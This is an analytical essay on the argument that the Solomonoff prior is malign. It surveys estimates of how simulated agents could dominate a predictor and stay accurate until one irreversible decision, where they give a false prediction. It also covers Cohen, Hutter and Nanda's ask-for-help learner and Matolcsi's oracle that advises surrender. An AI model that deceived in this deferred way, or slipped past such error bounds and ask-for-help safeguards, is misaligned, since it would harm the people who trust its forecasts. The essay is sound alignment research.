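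Another commenter in the thread argued, much as Cohen later did, that the successful agents would be those who happened to guess the right universe, chance events and channel, so their reasoning seemed to contribute nothing. Christiano replied that Solomonoff induction has to guess the same things. Leaving aside limits on computation, agents who picked programs at random would do no worse than the prior, and they could do better by skipping every world in which no important prediction is at stake.

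I find the first reason convincing when the agents are competing with a program that reads a camera. A civilization that can choose any place in its universe should be able to find one easier to describe than a hard drive. The last reason is harder to assess, because a program might concentrate on important decisions without containing any agents. Cohen made that possibility central to his case.

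### Whether a long shot is worth taking

X4vier and Cohen also doubted that agents would try to control the output. The agents would have to simulate many possible universes and study the people in them. X4vier thought the agents might prefer to spend the computing power on something they valued directly, especially if thousands of rival civilizations were trying to change the same predictions in different ways.

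Christiano replied that the agents could do most of the computing once and then send the results through many channels. He also thought the worry about rivals undermined itself, because if few civilizations try to influence the prior, each gets a lot of influence for its effort, and if so many try that the rewards become small, manipulators already hold most of the weight. X4vier accepted this. The reply assumes that a lone civilization could get a lot of influence, which Cohen later denied.

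Christiano also suggested that a civilization could give up less by deciding at random whether to make the attempt. If it makes the attempt with a probability of 1%, it gives up a hundredth as much on average, and its weight in the prior falls by only about 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%. The buyer pays $1 on average but also gets only a hundredth of a pair on average, so randomizing doesn't make a bad purchase worthwhile.

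The comparison fails if the agents are far ahead, because their influence isn't proportional to their weight. In Christiano's example they start with 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, or 99.9% of the total. Acting half the time leaves them with 500 times its weight, which is still 99.8%. Agents with a lead of 20 bits could act in one world in a thousand and keep a lead of 10 bits. If they are behind to begin with, acting at random makes their position worse, and the saving on shoes is no better than Cohen said. Nor does the trick work well against other manipulators, who would take up the weight that the agents gave away. (Christiano expects rival civilizations to strike bargains with one another instead.)

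So the agents' willingness to try depends partly on whether they would succeed. That makes it hard to treat the decision to try as a separate factor with a fixed penalty, as Cohen later did.

### When to start reading

Most simple machines would begin writing output long before life appeared in their universe. By the time anyone could control the output, the program would have printed an enormous number of bits that didn't match our data. The agents need an output rule that produces nothing until they are ready.

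The simplest rule of this kind waits for a fixed number of steps. Specifying an arbitrary second in the history of the visible universe takes about 59 bits, and a longer history takes more. This is why *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* includes the condition that the simulators evolve fairly early. A round number such as 10^100 takes far fewer bits to specify and gives the agents plenty of time, provided they still exist at that step and have guessed which round number the rule uses.

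A commenter on the July 2018 post that tried to clarify the argument proposed that the program start printing only after a certain pattern appears in one particular place. If the pattern would almost never occur naturally, the civilization can think for as long as it likes before producing it on purpose.

A trigger has to be rare, but its description can be short. Suppose the trigger is sixty-four 1s in a row from a cell that behaves like a series of coin flips. The expected wait is about 4 × 10^19 readings, which at one reading per second is roughly 90 times the age of the universe. Yet to describe this trigger, the program needs only the number 64 and an instruction to count. An irregular 64-bit pattern would be about as rare but would take about 64 bits to describe. Real cells don't behave like coin flips, and one that got stuck at 1 would set off the trigger too soon, so the program might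 need a slightly more complicated pattern. Christiano's examples avoid this problem by using physical events that nature never produces, such as collisions at energies that only an advanced civilization could reach.

Another commenter replied that the intended hypothesis also needs a start time, since the camera's recording begins at a particular moment. The agents may therefore need no extra bits for waiting when compared with a program that reads a camera. Cohen allowed 18 bits for waiting, which looks reasonable for a trigger of this kind, but he was comparing the agents with a different competitor.

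### Steiner's comparison of pointers

Charlie Steiner began the 2022 post as a skeptic, believing that there were too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them. Steiner changed position after doing some rough arithmetic.

Steiner takes the data to be everything an observer has sensed over a lifetime. Eighty years at 10 million bits per second is about 10^16 bits. Describing the Earth directly would take far more, since it has about 10^51 electrons, so the program computes the whole universe and then picks out the observer. The observer's memories needn't appear in the program, because it can describe the general kind of observer and then say which one it means. The two lengths are roughly these, with K used as before:

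Intended hypothesis: K(our universe) + K(kind of observer and reading rule) + log₂(number of such observers)

Agents' program: K(agents' universe) + K(their reading rule) + K(our universe) + log₂(number of users of the prior in our universe)

The last two terms for the agents are the length of a "start reading" code. The agents write many data streams, each after its own code, and the program must contain the code for ours. Since they target only people who use the prior to make decisions, they have fewer candidates to tell apart.

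Steiner expects the two universes to be about equally complex and the reading rules to differ by little, perhaps in the agents' favor. If we cancel those terms, the agents' hypothesis is simpler than the true one when log₂(observers ÷ users) is greater than K(our universe). If only one person ever consults the prior, Steiner concludes, the agents will manipulate that person's answer. If everyone consults it, the agents' pointer is no shorter, and their hypothesis has to specify our universe as well as their own, so the answers are probably safe. The danger is greatest for someone who is the first to use the prior and uses it for a decision that affects everything afterwards.

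Steiner says that our universe might take only a few hundred bits to specify. If it takes 300, the agents win if fewer than one observer in 10^90 uses the prior. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if only one of them used the prior, the agents would save about 37 bits and still be more than 260 behind.

Steiner gets a much bigger saving by counting observers in every branch of a quantum universe, where each chance event splits history. A reader objected that a few hundred bits should be enough to locate anything in the visible universe. Steiner replied that this is true of a classical universe, but in a quantum universe the program must also specify the branch. The number of branches is immense, because a person who listens to a Geiger counter for a few years observes about 10^8 bits of quantum randomness.

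But branching multiplies the users along with the observers. If the first person to consult the prior exists in a vast number of branches, with slightly different data in each, the agents also have to specify the branch. They benefit only from a high ratio of observers to users, and branching doesn't obviously change that ratio. Steiner's conclusion still holds if almost no branches contain anyone who uses the prior. It is also easier to reach if the agents can describe our universe in far fewer than 300 extra bits, as in Dai's example, where both worlds have the same laws.

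Steiner does address another difficulty. A user who really evaluated the universal prior would also be evaluating the agents' program, so agents who simulated that user all the way through would have to simulate themselves. Steiner has them run the user's universe only until the user asks the first question, when they can read off the data and write their continuation. This scenario requires the user to have a device that can do what no ordinary computer can. Nobody has one, so Steiner regards the malignity of the prior as mostly a curiosity.

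### The program that needs no agents

So far the agents have been competing with a program that computes our universe and reads a camera. Cohen's table adds another competitor, a program that considers the strings in the universal prior, keeps only those on which important decisions depend, and outputs them in proportion to their weight. It gets the same anthropic update as the agents, but it contains no agents who would later deliberately output a false prediction.

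Christiano had seen the need for something like this in 2018. He told X4vier that the intended hypothesis would probably also have to be a program that looks for important strings that somebody is trying to predict. It would then have to specify "important" in very few bits to compete with the agents.

Both programs produce a mixture of many important streams, including ours. Singling out our camera within that mixture takes the same number of extra bits for either program, so Cohen cancels those bits and estimates what remains. His ranges are 50% intervals for where his estimate would end up if he thought about it alone for an hour.

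| Item | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| Agents make a good guess at a controllable channel | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents' program** | **96** | |
| **Program that selects important streams directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

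The difference is 66 bits, which favors the direct program by 2^66 to 1, or about 7 × 10^19 to 1. After Christiano questioned what the channel estimate included, Cohen lowered it from 40 bits to 25. That reduces the agents' total to 81 bits and the odds against them to 2^51 to 1, or about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

Cohen says that the ranges are fairly correlated. If the estimates for both the agents and the direct program are at the low end, the agents are 29 bits behind, and if they are all at the high end, the agents are 177 bits behind. If the ranges were independent, the agents could come out ahead, since with every item at its low end they need 47 bits, 53 fewer than a direct program of 100 bits.

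I was surprised by how little the channel matters in this table. Even if guessing it took zero bits, the agents would still need 56 bits, 26 more than the direct program, which puts them behind by about 67 million to 1. Cohen's conclusion would therefore stand even if Christiano were right about everything to do with tapes and beacons. It depends much more on the 30 bits for the direct program.

To judge whether 30 bits is plausible, one can compare it with an estimate by Christiano. He argued in 2016 that a program for the universal prior, written in the prior's own language, would be far longer than the simplest universes written in that language. The agents avoid this problem because they build their own computers, which the program's text does not have to describe. He guessed that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, agents who control their output might have more than a millionth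 or a billionth of the prior's weight. Those fractions correspond to 20 and 30 bits, and they cover everything in the upper part of Cohen's table except the deception.

Cohen answered that simple laws could give rise to things other than life. Any universe with advanced agents must allow general computation, so universes where simple computations arise on their own should be at least as common as those where life does. A program that selects important streams might be one of these computations. This is possible, but our own universe offers little support for it. Here, life came first and then built the computers, and we know of no lifeless process that searches other worlds for important decisions.

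### What each side would have to search for

Christiano's last challenge was that the table compares two different kinds of program. The direct program scans many possible worlds for a complicated feature, an important decision that rests on a prediction. The agents' program computes one universe and depends on its inhabitants eventually finding the right channel. He proposed letting the agents' program also search across worlds, looking for some pattern that agents could engineer and printing whatever data the pattern contained. That would replace the first three items in the table. It would also remove most of the fourth if the pattern hardly ever appeared unless somebody made it deliberately.

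Both programs now scan, one for a pattern the agents engineered and the other for an important prediction. Christiano found it extremely likely that the easiest pattern for the agents to engineer would be simpler to specify than "an important prediction". The agents can choose any pattern they can make, including the most common sequence in their universe or its highest-energy event, while the direct program has to include a definition of importance.

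Cohen agreed that scanning would save the agents a significant number of bits, but said the program would also have to interpret a physical pattern as a string and decide what to do when several beacons disagreed. He added that a narrower target isn't always harder to describe, since "prime numbers" is simpler than "numbers with fewer than six factors". He very tentatively guessed that the two scans would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

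This greatly reduces the agents' disadvantage, which Cohen's original table put at a factor of nearly 10^20. If the agents' scan takes 30 bits, the same as the direct one, and we keep Cohen's 20 bits for the two decisions, the agents are 20 bits behind and have about a millionth of the weight. If their scan is 15 bits shorter, they are only 5 bits behind and have about 3% of the weight. If the scan also makes the 15-bit decision unnecessary, they are 10 bits ahead and have 99.9%.

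The two sides therefore disagree about one quantity: the length of the shortest program that finds important predictions directly, minus the length of the shortest one that finds data written by agents who will later deceive. Each additional bit doubles the odds in favor of the second program. Christiano thought the difference was large and positive, calling the comparison "a blow-out", though he was less sure that sophisticated civilizations would want to attempt the deception. Cohen thought it was probably negative, or at most small. Neither wrote out either program, so both were relying on intuition about how many bits it takes to specify "important".

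## Which predictions the agents would falsify, and how many errors the prior allows

The *anthropic update* is the saving that simulated agents make by ignoring data streams that don't matter to them. Christiano's argument depends heavily on its size.

### Giving up on most of the streams

A predictor's probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose 1,024 data streams are equally likely, and only one of them informs a decision that anyone would want to influence. A predictor that treats them all alike gives each a probability of 2^(−10). Agents who care only about the important stream can give it nearly all their probability, and so predict it about 10 bits better. They predict the other 1,023 streams very badly, but they had nothing to gain from a false prediction there.

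The agents can ignore streams that no important decision depends on. They can also ignore streams watched by people whose universal machine makes the agents' universe long to describe, because the agents would have almost no weight with those people, however well they predicted. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important. The first guess is worth 20 to 30 bits and the second about 10, for a total of 30 to 40.

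Xu concludes that agents quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior once it is used for an important decision. That doesn't follow from these guesses alone. Xu's central estimate was that specifying the agents' universe takes 128 bits. If the agents otherwise need as many bits as the intended hypothesis to single out our stream, then even after a saving of 40 bits, their hypothesis is 88 bits longer than the intended one.

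The saving could be larger. In a 2018 discussion of the argument, one commenter supposed that only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which would save about 50 bits. The commenter added that a robot's camera is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to specify. The largest saving is in the generous case from earlier, where the agents save the camera's entire 327-bit address. All these figures are for a competitor that, unlike Cohen's direct program, doesn't select for importance.

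### The lexical update

The part of the saving that comes from the choice of machine is called the *lexical update*. The term comes from a January 2020 post by the LessWrong user interstice, which *Malign Prior Arguments* lists among the main contributions.

Call the machine we use for our universal prior U′. The agents who matter to us live in universes with short descriptions in U′, because the others have little weight. A commenter on interstice's post compared the probability that a direct search would arrive at our stream with the probability that such agents would. All the probabilities are measured in the language of U′:

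Direct search: P(our world) × P(someone makes important predictions | our world) × P(they use U′ | they make important predictions) × P(us | someone uses U′)

Agents: P(our world) × P(us | someone uses U′)

The agents skip the two middle factors because they only look for people who use U′. If one in a thousand worlds like ours contained anybody making important predictions, and one in a million such predictors used U′, the agents would save 30 bits.

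Interstice had first thought that the agents would need both to adjust their idea of importance to match ours and to locate our world. After this exchange, interstice restated the argument with a function Q(X, Y), which lists every place where somebody uses Y as a universal prior, weighted by the effect on programs that are short in X. U is a machine in whose language our universe is simple. A direct program that uses Q has to describe both U and U′. The agents' program needs something to make its inhabitants care about U-simple worlds, but it saves K(U′), measured in the language of U′ itself, because the inhabitants can work out that their own physics is simple in that language.

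This is similar to the added length that Christiano thought would rule out any program for the universal prior written in the prior's own language. Its size depends on the language. If a description of U′ in its own language takes 300 bits, the agents save 300 bits. But on a machine with a command like Python's exec, the saving might be very small. Interstice also assumed, for the sake of argument, that some short program computes Q, though nobody has written one.

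### Gaining weight as the data arrive

Christiano argued that agents who imitate the important data streams will gain weight, on average, as people condition on more data. Here p is the universal prior, and q is the distribution of all the streams that people feed into systems that use p for important decisions, weighted by importance. The agents try to sample from q. In Christiano's picture, they simulate many civilizations and note the data that each gives to its Solomonoff inductor. They favor streams from civilizations whose prior gives the agents' own universe a lot of weight, and streams where a false prediction would be especially valuable to them. Then they output the streams they sampled.

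The mathematical fact behind the argument is that no distribution predicts samples from q better than q does. For any other distribution r,

Σ q(x) · log₂(q(x) / r(x)) ≥ 0, summing over all streams x

The left side is the average number of extra bits that r loses. Suppose three quarters of the important streams continue with a 1 at some step. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 3/4 loses 0.81 bits on average, and one that gives it 1/2 loses 1 bit. The agents gain 0.19 bits at that step, or a factor of about 1.14.

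The result compares the agents with the mixture as a whole, averaged over all the places where people use p for important decisions. The agents can still do worse than the intended hypothesis on our particular stream. That hypothesis contains our physics and a pointer to our camera, so it may predict every bit with certainty, while the agents incur log loss as the data reveal which of the important streams this is. Every important stream has some program like this, whose length already includes the information needed to identify the stream. So the result doesn't show whether the agents' program is shorter than the intended one.

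Cohen accepted the mathematics only for agents who control the whole output of their universe and have deliberately made it resemble a sample from q.

### Beginnings that lead to a decision

In July 2018 Vlad Mikulik restated the argument in a way that doesn't depend on the details of any alien civilization. His version has two strings, S and S′, that begin identically, and people will use the shared beginning to make a pivotal decision. S continues as the real world would, while S′ continues in a way that no ordinary process would produce. The shortest program that prints S′ without involving any reasoner is therefore very long.

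That length leaves room for a program that contains a reasoner. The program can run for any length of time, so the reasoner can search through possible worlds and find the beginnings on which pivotal decisions depend. If people expecting S′ would serve its goals, it writes S′. If the ordinary program for S′ takes 10,000 bits and the one with the reasoner takes 1,200, S′ is 2^8,800 times as probable as its ordinary program would make it.

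If the intended program for S takes 1,000 bits, however, S′ is still only 2^(−200) times as probable as S. Mikulik's version shows that the prior gives some strange continuations more probability than they seem to deserve. An argument that people would notice must also show that S′ is within a few bits of S, and Mikulik read Christiano's story about alien civilizations as an attempt to show this.

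One reader objected that a program targeting this beginning would have to contain it, and so would need about as many bits as S does. Mikulik replied that the reasoner finds the pivotal beginnings by itself, and if there are only a few, the program needs very little information to specify which one to use. Mikulik granted that other reasoners might promote S, which would leave the balance between S and S′ unclear. He still counted the prior as malign, because the prediction would depend on what the reasoners wanted and very little on our world.

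Mikulik's main remaining doubt was whether anybody would ever act on the true prior. If the reasoners expect nobody to, they have no reason to spend resources manipulating it. Xu makes a similar point about symmetry. If civilizations generally realize that the prior is malign, they won't use it for decisions, and then nobody gains by trying to influence it. But this argument fails if some civilization has so much computing power that it could act on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers the idea.

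### Agents who want different things

Mikulik's uncertainty about the balance between S and S′ leads to a common objection. Different civilizations want different things, so for every one that pushes a decision one way, another should push it the other way. If their efforts cancel out, none of them gains anything by trying, so they may not bother.

One of Xu's replies is that, for any given universal machine, a single simple universe may have most of the influence. If the simplest suitable universe is 10 bits shorter than the next, it has about 1,000 times the weight. That advantage may not be decisive, because the number of programs also grows exponentially with length. A thousand suitable universes that are each 10 bits longer would together roughly match the simplest one. A contributor to the discussion under *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* observes that, because of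 this growth, any probability distribution over programs must fall off at least exponentially with length, so the universal prior penalizes length about as mildly as it can. Whether one universe dominates depends on how common suitable universes are at each length, which nobody knows.

Xu also suggests that civilizations with different values will care about different decisions, so any one decision may attract few competitors. If a hundred civilizations, each from an equally influential universe, want to control the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1%. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average. If they chose independently, there would be about a 37% chance that exactly one acts, a 37% chance that none does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

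The last reply is that the civilizations could bargain even though they can't communicate. Each could work out what the others would agree to and do its part, expecting them to do the same, which the literature calls acausal trade. Christiano thinks they would probably make such bargains early in their history and then use only enough resources to make sure that agents of some kind dominate. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth is less sure they could, because each civilization lives in a computable universe and can't compute the universal prior, so it may find it hard to reason about the others. Wyeth adds in the comments that the danger could remain even if coordination failed, because the values of such civilizations may have something in common that pushes predictions in the same direction.

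A more basic problem with the objection is that cancelling the agents' influence doesn't restore the correct prediction. Suppose the next bit will certainly be a 1, and agents hold 99.9% of the weight. If half of them predict 1 and half predict 0, the user sees a probability of about 50%. No agent has gained control, but the prediction is useless. If the user has asked for a 1,000-bit computer program, the agents' influences may not cancel at all. Each civilization proposes its own program, and a user who draws one answer from the prediction will almost certainly get one of theirs. Cancellation would protect the user only if it discouraged the agents from trying at all, or made them settle for honest predictions.

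### Keeping the machine secret

If the agents gain by targeting users of a particular universal machine, the users could try to hide which machine they will choose. Xu proposes making the choice depend on very precise historical data. The agents would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out which machine the users picked, which might take too much computation.

Suppose the users measure the weather in a thousand places and use the results to choose among a billion machines. Agents who can simulate the weather exactly will keep only the histories that lead to a machine they like. Agents who can't must spread their probability over all the histories, most of which lead to machines that give them no weight. They would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu first guessed, but keep the 10 bits for targeting important decisions.

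A comment on Wyeth's post suggests that keeping the choice of universal machine secret would take deliberate effort, because people will tend to build one that looks simple given the laws of their own universe, and agents who understand those laws could guess it. Xu's proposal also assumes that every civilization with much weight would find precise histories hard to simulate, and that these civilizations can't coordinate. If they can, they could strike a bargain that covers all the machines at once, with whichever civilization the draw favors acting for the rest.

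Choosing the machine at random to keep it secret could also backfire. A random machine might give our physics a much longer description than a sensible machine would, and the intended hypothesis would then lose more bits of prior weight than the agents' hypothesis did.

### A hundred errors from a thousand bits

Suppose the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and predicts every bit with certainty. The guarantee from the first section then limits Solomonoff induction's total log loss to at most 1,000 bits.

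A *decisive error* here is a prediction that gives the truth a probability of 2^(−10) or less. Each one adds at least 10 bits of loss, so a total of 1,000 bits allows at most 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 decisive errors. If giving the truth a probability of one half or less is enough to do harm, each error adds at least 1 bit and there could be up to 1,000.

Making only 100 errors would be excellent for many purposes, such as weather forecasting, but the bound doesn't limit the harm that any one error does. Agents who choose when to cause an error will choose a time when a single one is enough to achieve their goal. In Xu's example, the user asks which program to write and run next, and may get no chance to ask again after a wrong answer.

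The number of errors the agents can actually make depends on their lead. After one decisive error, the programs that caused it are gone, and a second error of the same size requires that the remaining malign programs still have about 1,000 times the weight of the truth. A hundred errors would take a hundred layers of malign programs, each layer about 1,000 times lighter than the one before. More generally, if the intended hypothesis now holds a share w of the total weight, the number of decisive errors still to come is at most

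−log₂(w) / 10

The agents could cause two such errors if they have a lead of 20 bits, but can't cause any if they are 20 bits behind. A long record of correct predictions doesn't change these figures.

Some errors don't count against the bound, because log loss arises only when the true bit arrives. In the sealed-room example, people use the prior so that nobody has to spend a year thinking. If nobody goes into the room, no true answer arrives, so the agents' programs incur no loss for predicting a false one, and the agents could do the same again the next day.

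### The argument over whether the bounds give safety

Reviewers of Xu's post had already discussed this limitation. One argued that the guarantee must eventually rule out malign agents, because with enough data before the first important question, any program that departs from the truth will have lost its weight. The reviewer conceded that nobody could know how much data was enough, and made an exception for worlds that respond to the predictor's output. Such worlds contain a Solomonoff inductor, so they aren't computable and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

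Another participant replied that two assumptions are enough to bring the problem back: the user gets no feedback on some important decisions, and the agents can recognize those decisions. The agents can then be honest everywhere else. The reviewer liked this framing but thought that catastrophes weren't central to it. In the reviewer's view, what matters is whether people can tell the right answer for every class of question that an agent might single out, because they can then include such questions in the training data. The reply was that people also have to find those questions. If they can't produce them in advance, they may meet the first one in a situation from which they can't recover.

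The same disagreement arose in 2025 in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter favored a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time, and said that it still behaves sanely. It makes at most K bits' worth of errors more than any efficient predictor of length K. An opponent asked what would stop the winning program from having goals of its own, and the first commenter cited the error bounds. The opponent replied that a program with goals can wait as long as it wants before making a false prediction, or can lie only about the results of actions that nobody is likely to take. The opponent offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds could rule this out.

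The first commenter then clarified that the bound covers the total expected loss over all the data, not just the average or asymptotic loss. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a program can predict a billion bits correctly, then make one 10-bit error, and still be far below a bound of 1,000 bits. The bound would give safety if the harm from each error were roughly proportional to its log loss, or if people could tolerate 100 errors of any kind, but it doesn't give safety for decisions that can't be undone.

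### Pivotal moments become rarer

Wyeth gives a different reason to expect the danger to fade. A hypothesis on which simulators interfere with our world has to specify when they do it. Few moments have short descriptions, because there are fewer than 2^21 descriptions of 20 bits or less. In the first 2^40 seconds of a data stream (about 35,000 years), at most one second in 500,000 can have a description that short. The people in the simulated world should therefore eventually learn that they aren't in the kind of simulation that simulators interfere with.

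How quickly they learn it depends on how eager the simulators are to interfere. If a hypothesis gives a 10% chance of interference at each pivotal moment, it loses 0.15 bits each time one passes without interference. After 100 such moments it has lost 15 bits, which would erase a 10-bit lead but only slightly reduce a 200-bit lead. Wyeth grants that the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows very slowly, so the fear of interference could affect people's decisions for many years, particularly at important moments.

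Wei Dai thought the simulators could avoid the loss altogether. They could stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and reuse the computers to start a new one from an untouched copy. New simulations would keep replacing those that the data had ruled out, so the simulations' combined weight relative to the real world would not fall.

The malign programs cannot keep causing errors forever, because the universal prior fixes every program's weight at the start and the weights sum to at most one. The data eliminate each malign program when it first predicts something false, so the total weight of those remaining must shrink towards zero. The intended hypothesis keeps its weight of 2^(−1000) and eventually outweighs them. But the simulators can spread their weight over so many different times of first error that this takes a very long time, and the argument does not show that the important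 decisions come afterwards.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

The user could also change how the hypotheses are combined. An average lets the heaviest hypothesis decide. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that acts by itself only as far as all its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for help. (The first author is the Michael Cohen of the previous section.)

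Their learner imitates a person, the *demonstrator*, who is always available to take over. Each hypothesis is a possible policy for the demonstrator, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. At each step the learner does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by their current weight, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose as evidence.
2. It keeps the n-th policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n, where α is a small number set in advance.
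3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the policies it has kept gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the learner has kept two policies. The first, which is the true one, assigns 90% probability to a safe action and 10% to a risky one. The second assigns them 60% and 40%. The learner takes the safe action with probability 60% and the risky one with probability 10%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time.

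Now suppose the second policy is malign. It has agreed with the true policy for a million steps and has a million times its weight, but now gives the risky action 100%, while the true policy gives the safe action 100%. A learner that averaged the policies by weight would almost certainly choose the risky action. This learner instead uses the minimum probability that the policies give each action. Both minimums are zero, so it asks the demonstrator, who chooses the safe action, which rules out the malign policy. As long as the learner has kept the true policy, its probability of taking any action without asking is never higher than the demonstrator's, so malign policies can do little besides waste the demonstrator's time.

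Cohen and colleagues prove two complementary results. Here w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, and A is the number of possible actions.

Probability that the true policy is always among those kept ≥ 1 − α/w

Expected sum, over all time, of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

The first can be understood through the ratio of the total weight to the true policy's weight. This ratio starts at 1/w. When the data come from the true policy, the ratio does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. The learner can't drop the true policy before the ratio reaches 1/α. If α is a thousandth of w, the true policy stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 99.9%.

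The second result means that the learner asks less and less often. It may never stop asking, but the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking can only be finite if those probabilities shrink toward zero. The first result alone would be easy to achieve, since a learner that always asked would imitate the demonstrator perfectly.

Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the learner acting, provided that the world responds to actions the same way whoever chose them. The result needs a proof because the learner's requests for help can shift the odds slightly. In the first example above, the risky action happens 10% of the time by the learner's choice and another 3% because the demonstrator picks it when asked, so 13% in all. For very rare events, the bound is weak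 because it shrinks roughly with the inverse cube of the logarithm of the event's probability. Doubling the number of zeros in that probability lowers the bound only about eightfold.

Cohen and colleagues also tried the method on a small simulated problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each feature has a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client, which makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if they find strong evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. With α set to 10^(−14), the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, so the method did far better than its guarantee.

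None of those policies was deceptive, and malign ones would be much harder for the imitator to handle. Cohen and colleagues describe a bad case in which many policies of similar weight almost agree with the true one, but each departs from it at a different step. The true policy then gains very little weight from each answer. Malign hypotheses that each wait for a different moment to deviate would create this situation. Letting the demonstrator act for a long time at the start ordinarily helps because it eliminates most of the wrong policies, but it doesn't eliminate those that behave perfectly until later.

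Choosing α is the more serious difficulty. It must be below w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w. For a 1,000-bit truth, w is 2^(−1000), and setting α to 2^(−1010) would keep the truth among the leading policies with at least 99.9% probability. But the learner would then have to consider nearly every policy that fits the data and has a description of up to about 1,000 bits, and it would ask whenever any of them disagreed. The limit on the sum of cubes would exceed 2^4,000.

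Raising α means the learner asks fewer questions, but it brings back the original problem. In the reviews of Xu's post, someone suggested that an AI could stop and ask its supervisor whenever its motivations conflicted. The reply was that an AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would always be stopped, while one with some tolerance would follow the malign hypotheses if they really are astronomically more likely. A later comment put the limit at about 30 bits. Once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, a threshold of one in a billion excludes the true hypothesis. If the remaining malign policies all agree, the learner will act on their false prediction without asking.

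The true policy may also be missing from the list. The theorems assume that one of the policies describes the demonstrator exactly, but Cohen and colleagues accept that any computational model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. They hope that a good approximation would do nearly as well, but its losses add up. If the best honest approximation loses a hundredth of a bit more per step than agents who can simulate the demonstrator more precisely, it will be 10,000 bits behind after a million steps. Because the gap keeps growing, no fixed α will keep the approximation among the leading policies.

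## Whether a predictor would be wrong to believe it is simulated

If malign hypotheses hold most of the prior's weight, then by the prior's own standard the data probably come from a simulation, and the right forecast would allow for the simulators' interference. Cole Wyeth once doubted Christiano's argument for this reason, according to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth thought that if Solomonoff induction gives serious weight to "simulation lords", people should too, and there was no attack to defend against.

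Suppose a predictor's observations occur in 1,000 places, one real world and 999 simulations, and that tomorrow all the simulators will produce the same event, which won't happen in the real world. A predictor that gives this event a probability of 99.9% is perfectly calibrated, because 999 of its 1,000 copies will see it. But people in the real world get a nearly certain forecast of something that won't happen, and they may act on it. So even if the objection is right that the belief is justified, the predictor could still be unsafe to use. The objection could also be wrong about the belief, if the prior gives simulations too much weight.

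### An honest oracle and an alien treaty

David Matolcsi's version of the argument, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, leaves out the universal prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best prediction of what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with a neighboring alien civilization and must either go to war or give up territory. People ask the oracle how likely the President would be to approve of each decision ten years later. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are costly and unjust, so war should get the higher probability of approval.

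The oracle reasons differently:

1. It's cheap to simulate an oracle and its observations and nothing else. There could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one that faces such a decision, so this oracle is probably simulated.
2. One reason to run these simulations is to influence real oracles, which will go through the same reasoning and can't tell that they are real.
3. Human values look unusual among the civilizations that might exist, and the aliens' values look more common. The simulators therefore probably favor the aliens.
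4. The simulators can arrange what a simulated oracle sees. If it recommends war, they show it a disapproving President, and if it recommends giving in, they show it an approving one.
5. Approval is therefore more likely after giving in, and the oracle says so.

The real humans then hand over the territory. The oracle hasn't lied to them, and if its reasoning about the simulators is correct, nearly all its copies will see their predictions come true.

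One difficulty is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer on one of the surrendered planets asks why anyone who only wanted to influence an oracle would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has just heard. Living a whole life on a farm is evidence against being in a tiny simulation, but only the farmer has that evidence.

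Matolcsi thinks the humans' bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities. Even an oracle that took their existence for granted could conclude that they were all in a simulation of Earth, since simulating Earth would still take few resources relative to the value of influencing a universe's future. The humans needed to know the *expected value* of each choice, which weights the probability of each outcome by how much is at stake.

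Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are a million simulated crises for each real one. Going to war is better by 10^12 units in the real world, because large parts of the universe depend on the result, and giving in is better by 1 unit in each simulation. Across all the copies, war gains 10^12 units and giving in gains 10^6, so war is the better policy by a factor of a million, even though giving in leads to approval 99.9999% of the time.

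Matolcsi reasons the same way about everyday life. Simulators may be especially interested in how people think about simulations, so anyone writing about the subject has a decent chance of being in a short simulation of just that activity. The simulation might end with a message of thanks in the sky, but Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 on seeing it, because the winnings would be worthless in a world about to end. Matolcsi would let decisions be affected by the possibility that a simulation is large, or that its creators offer rewards in the world outside, and regards these as fair deals.

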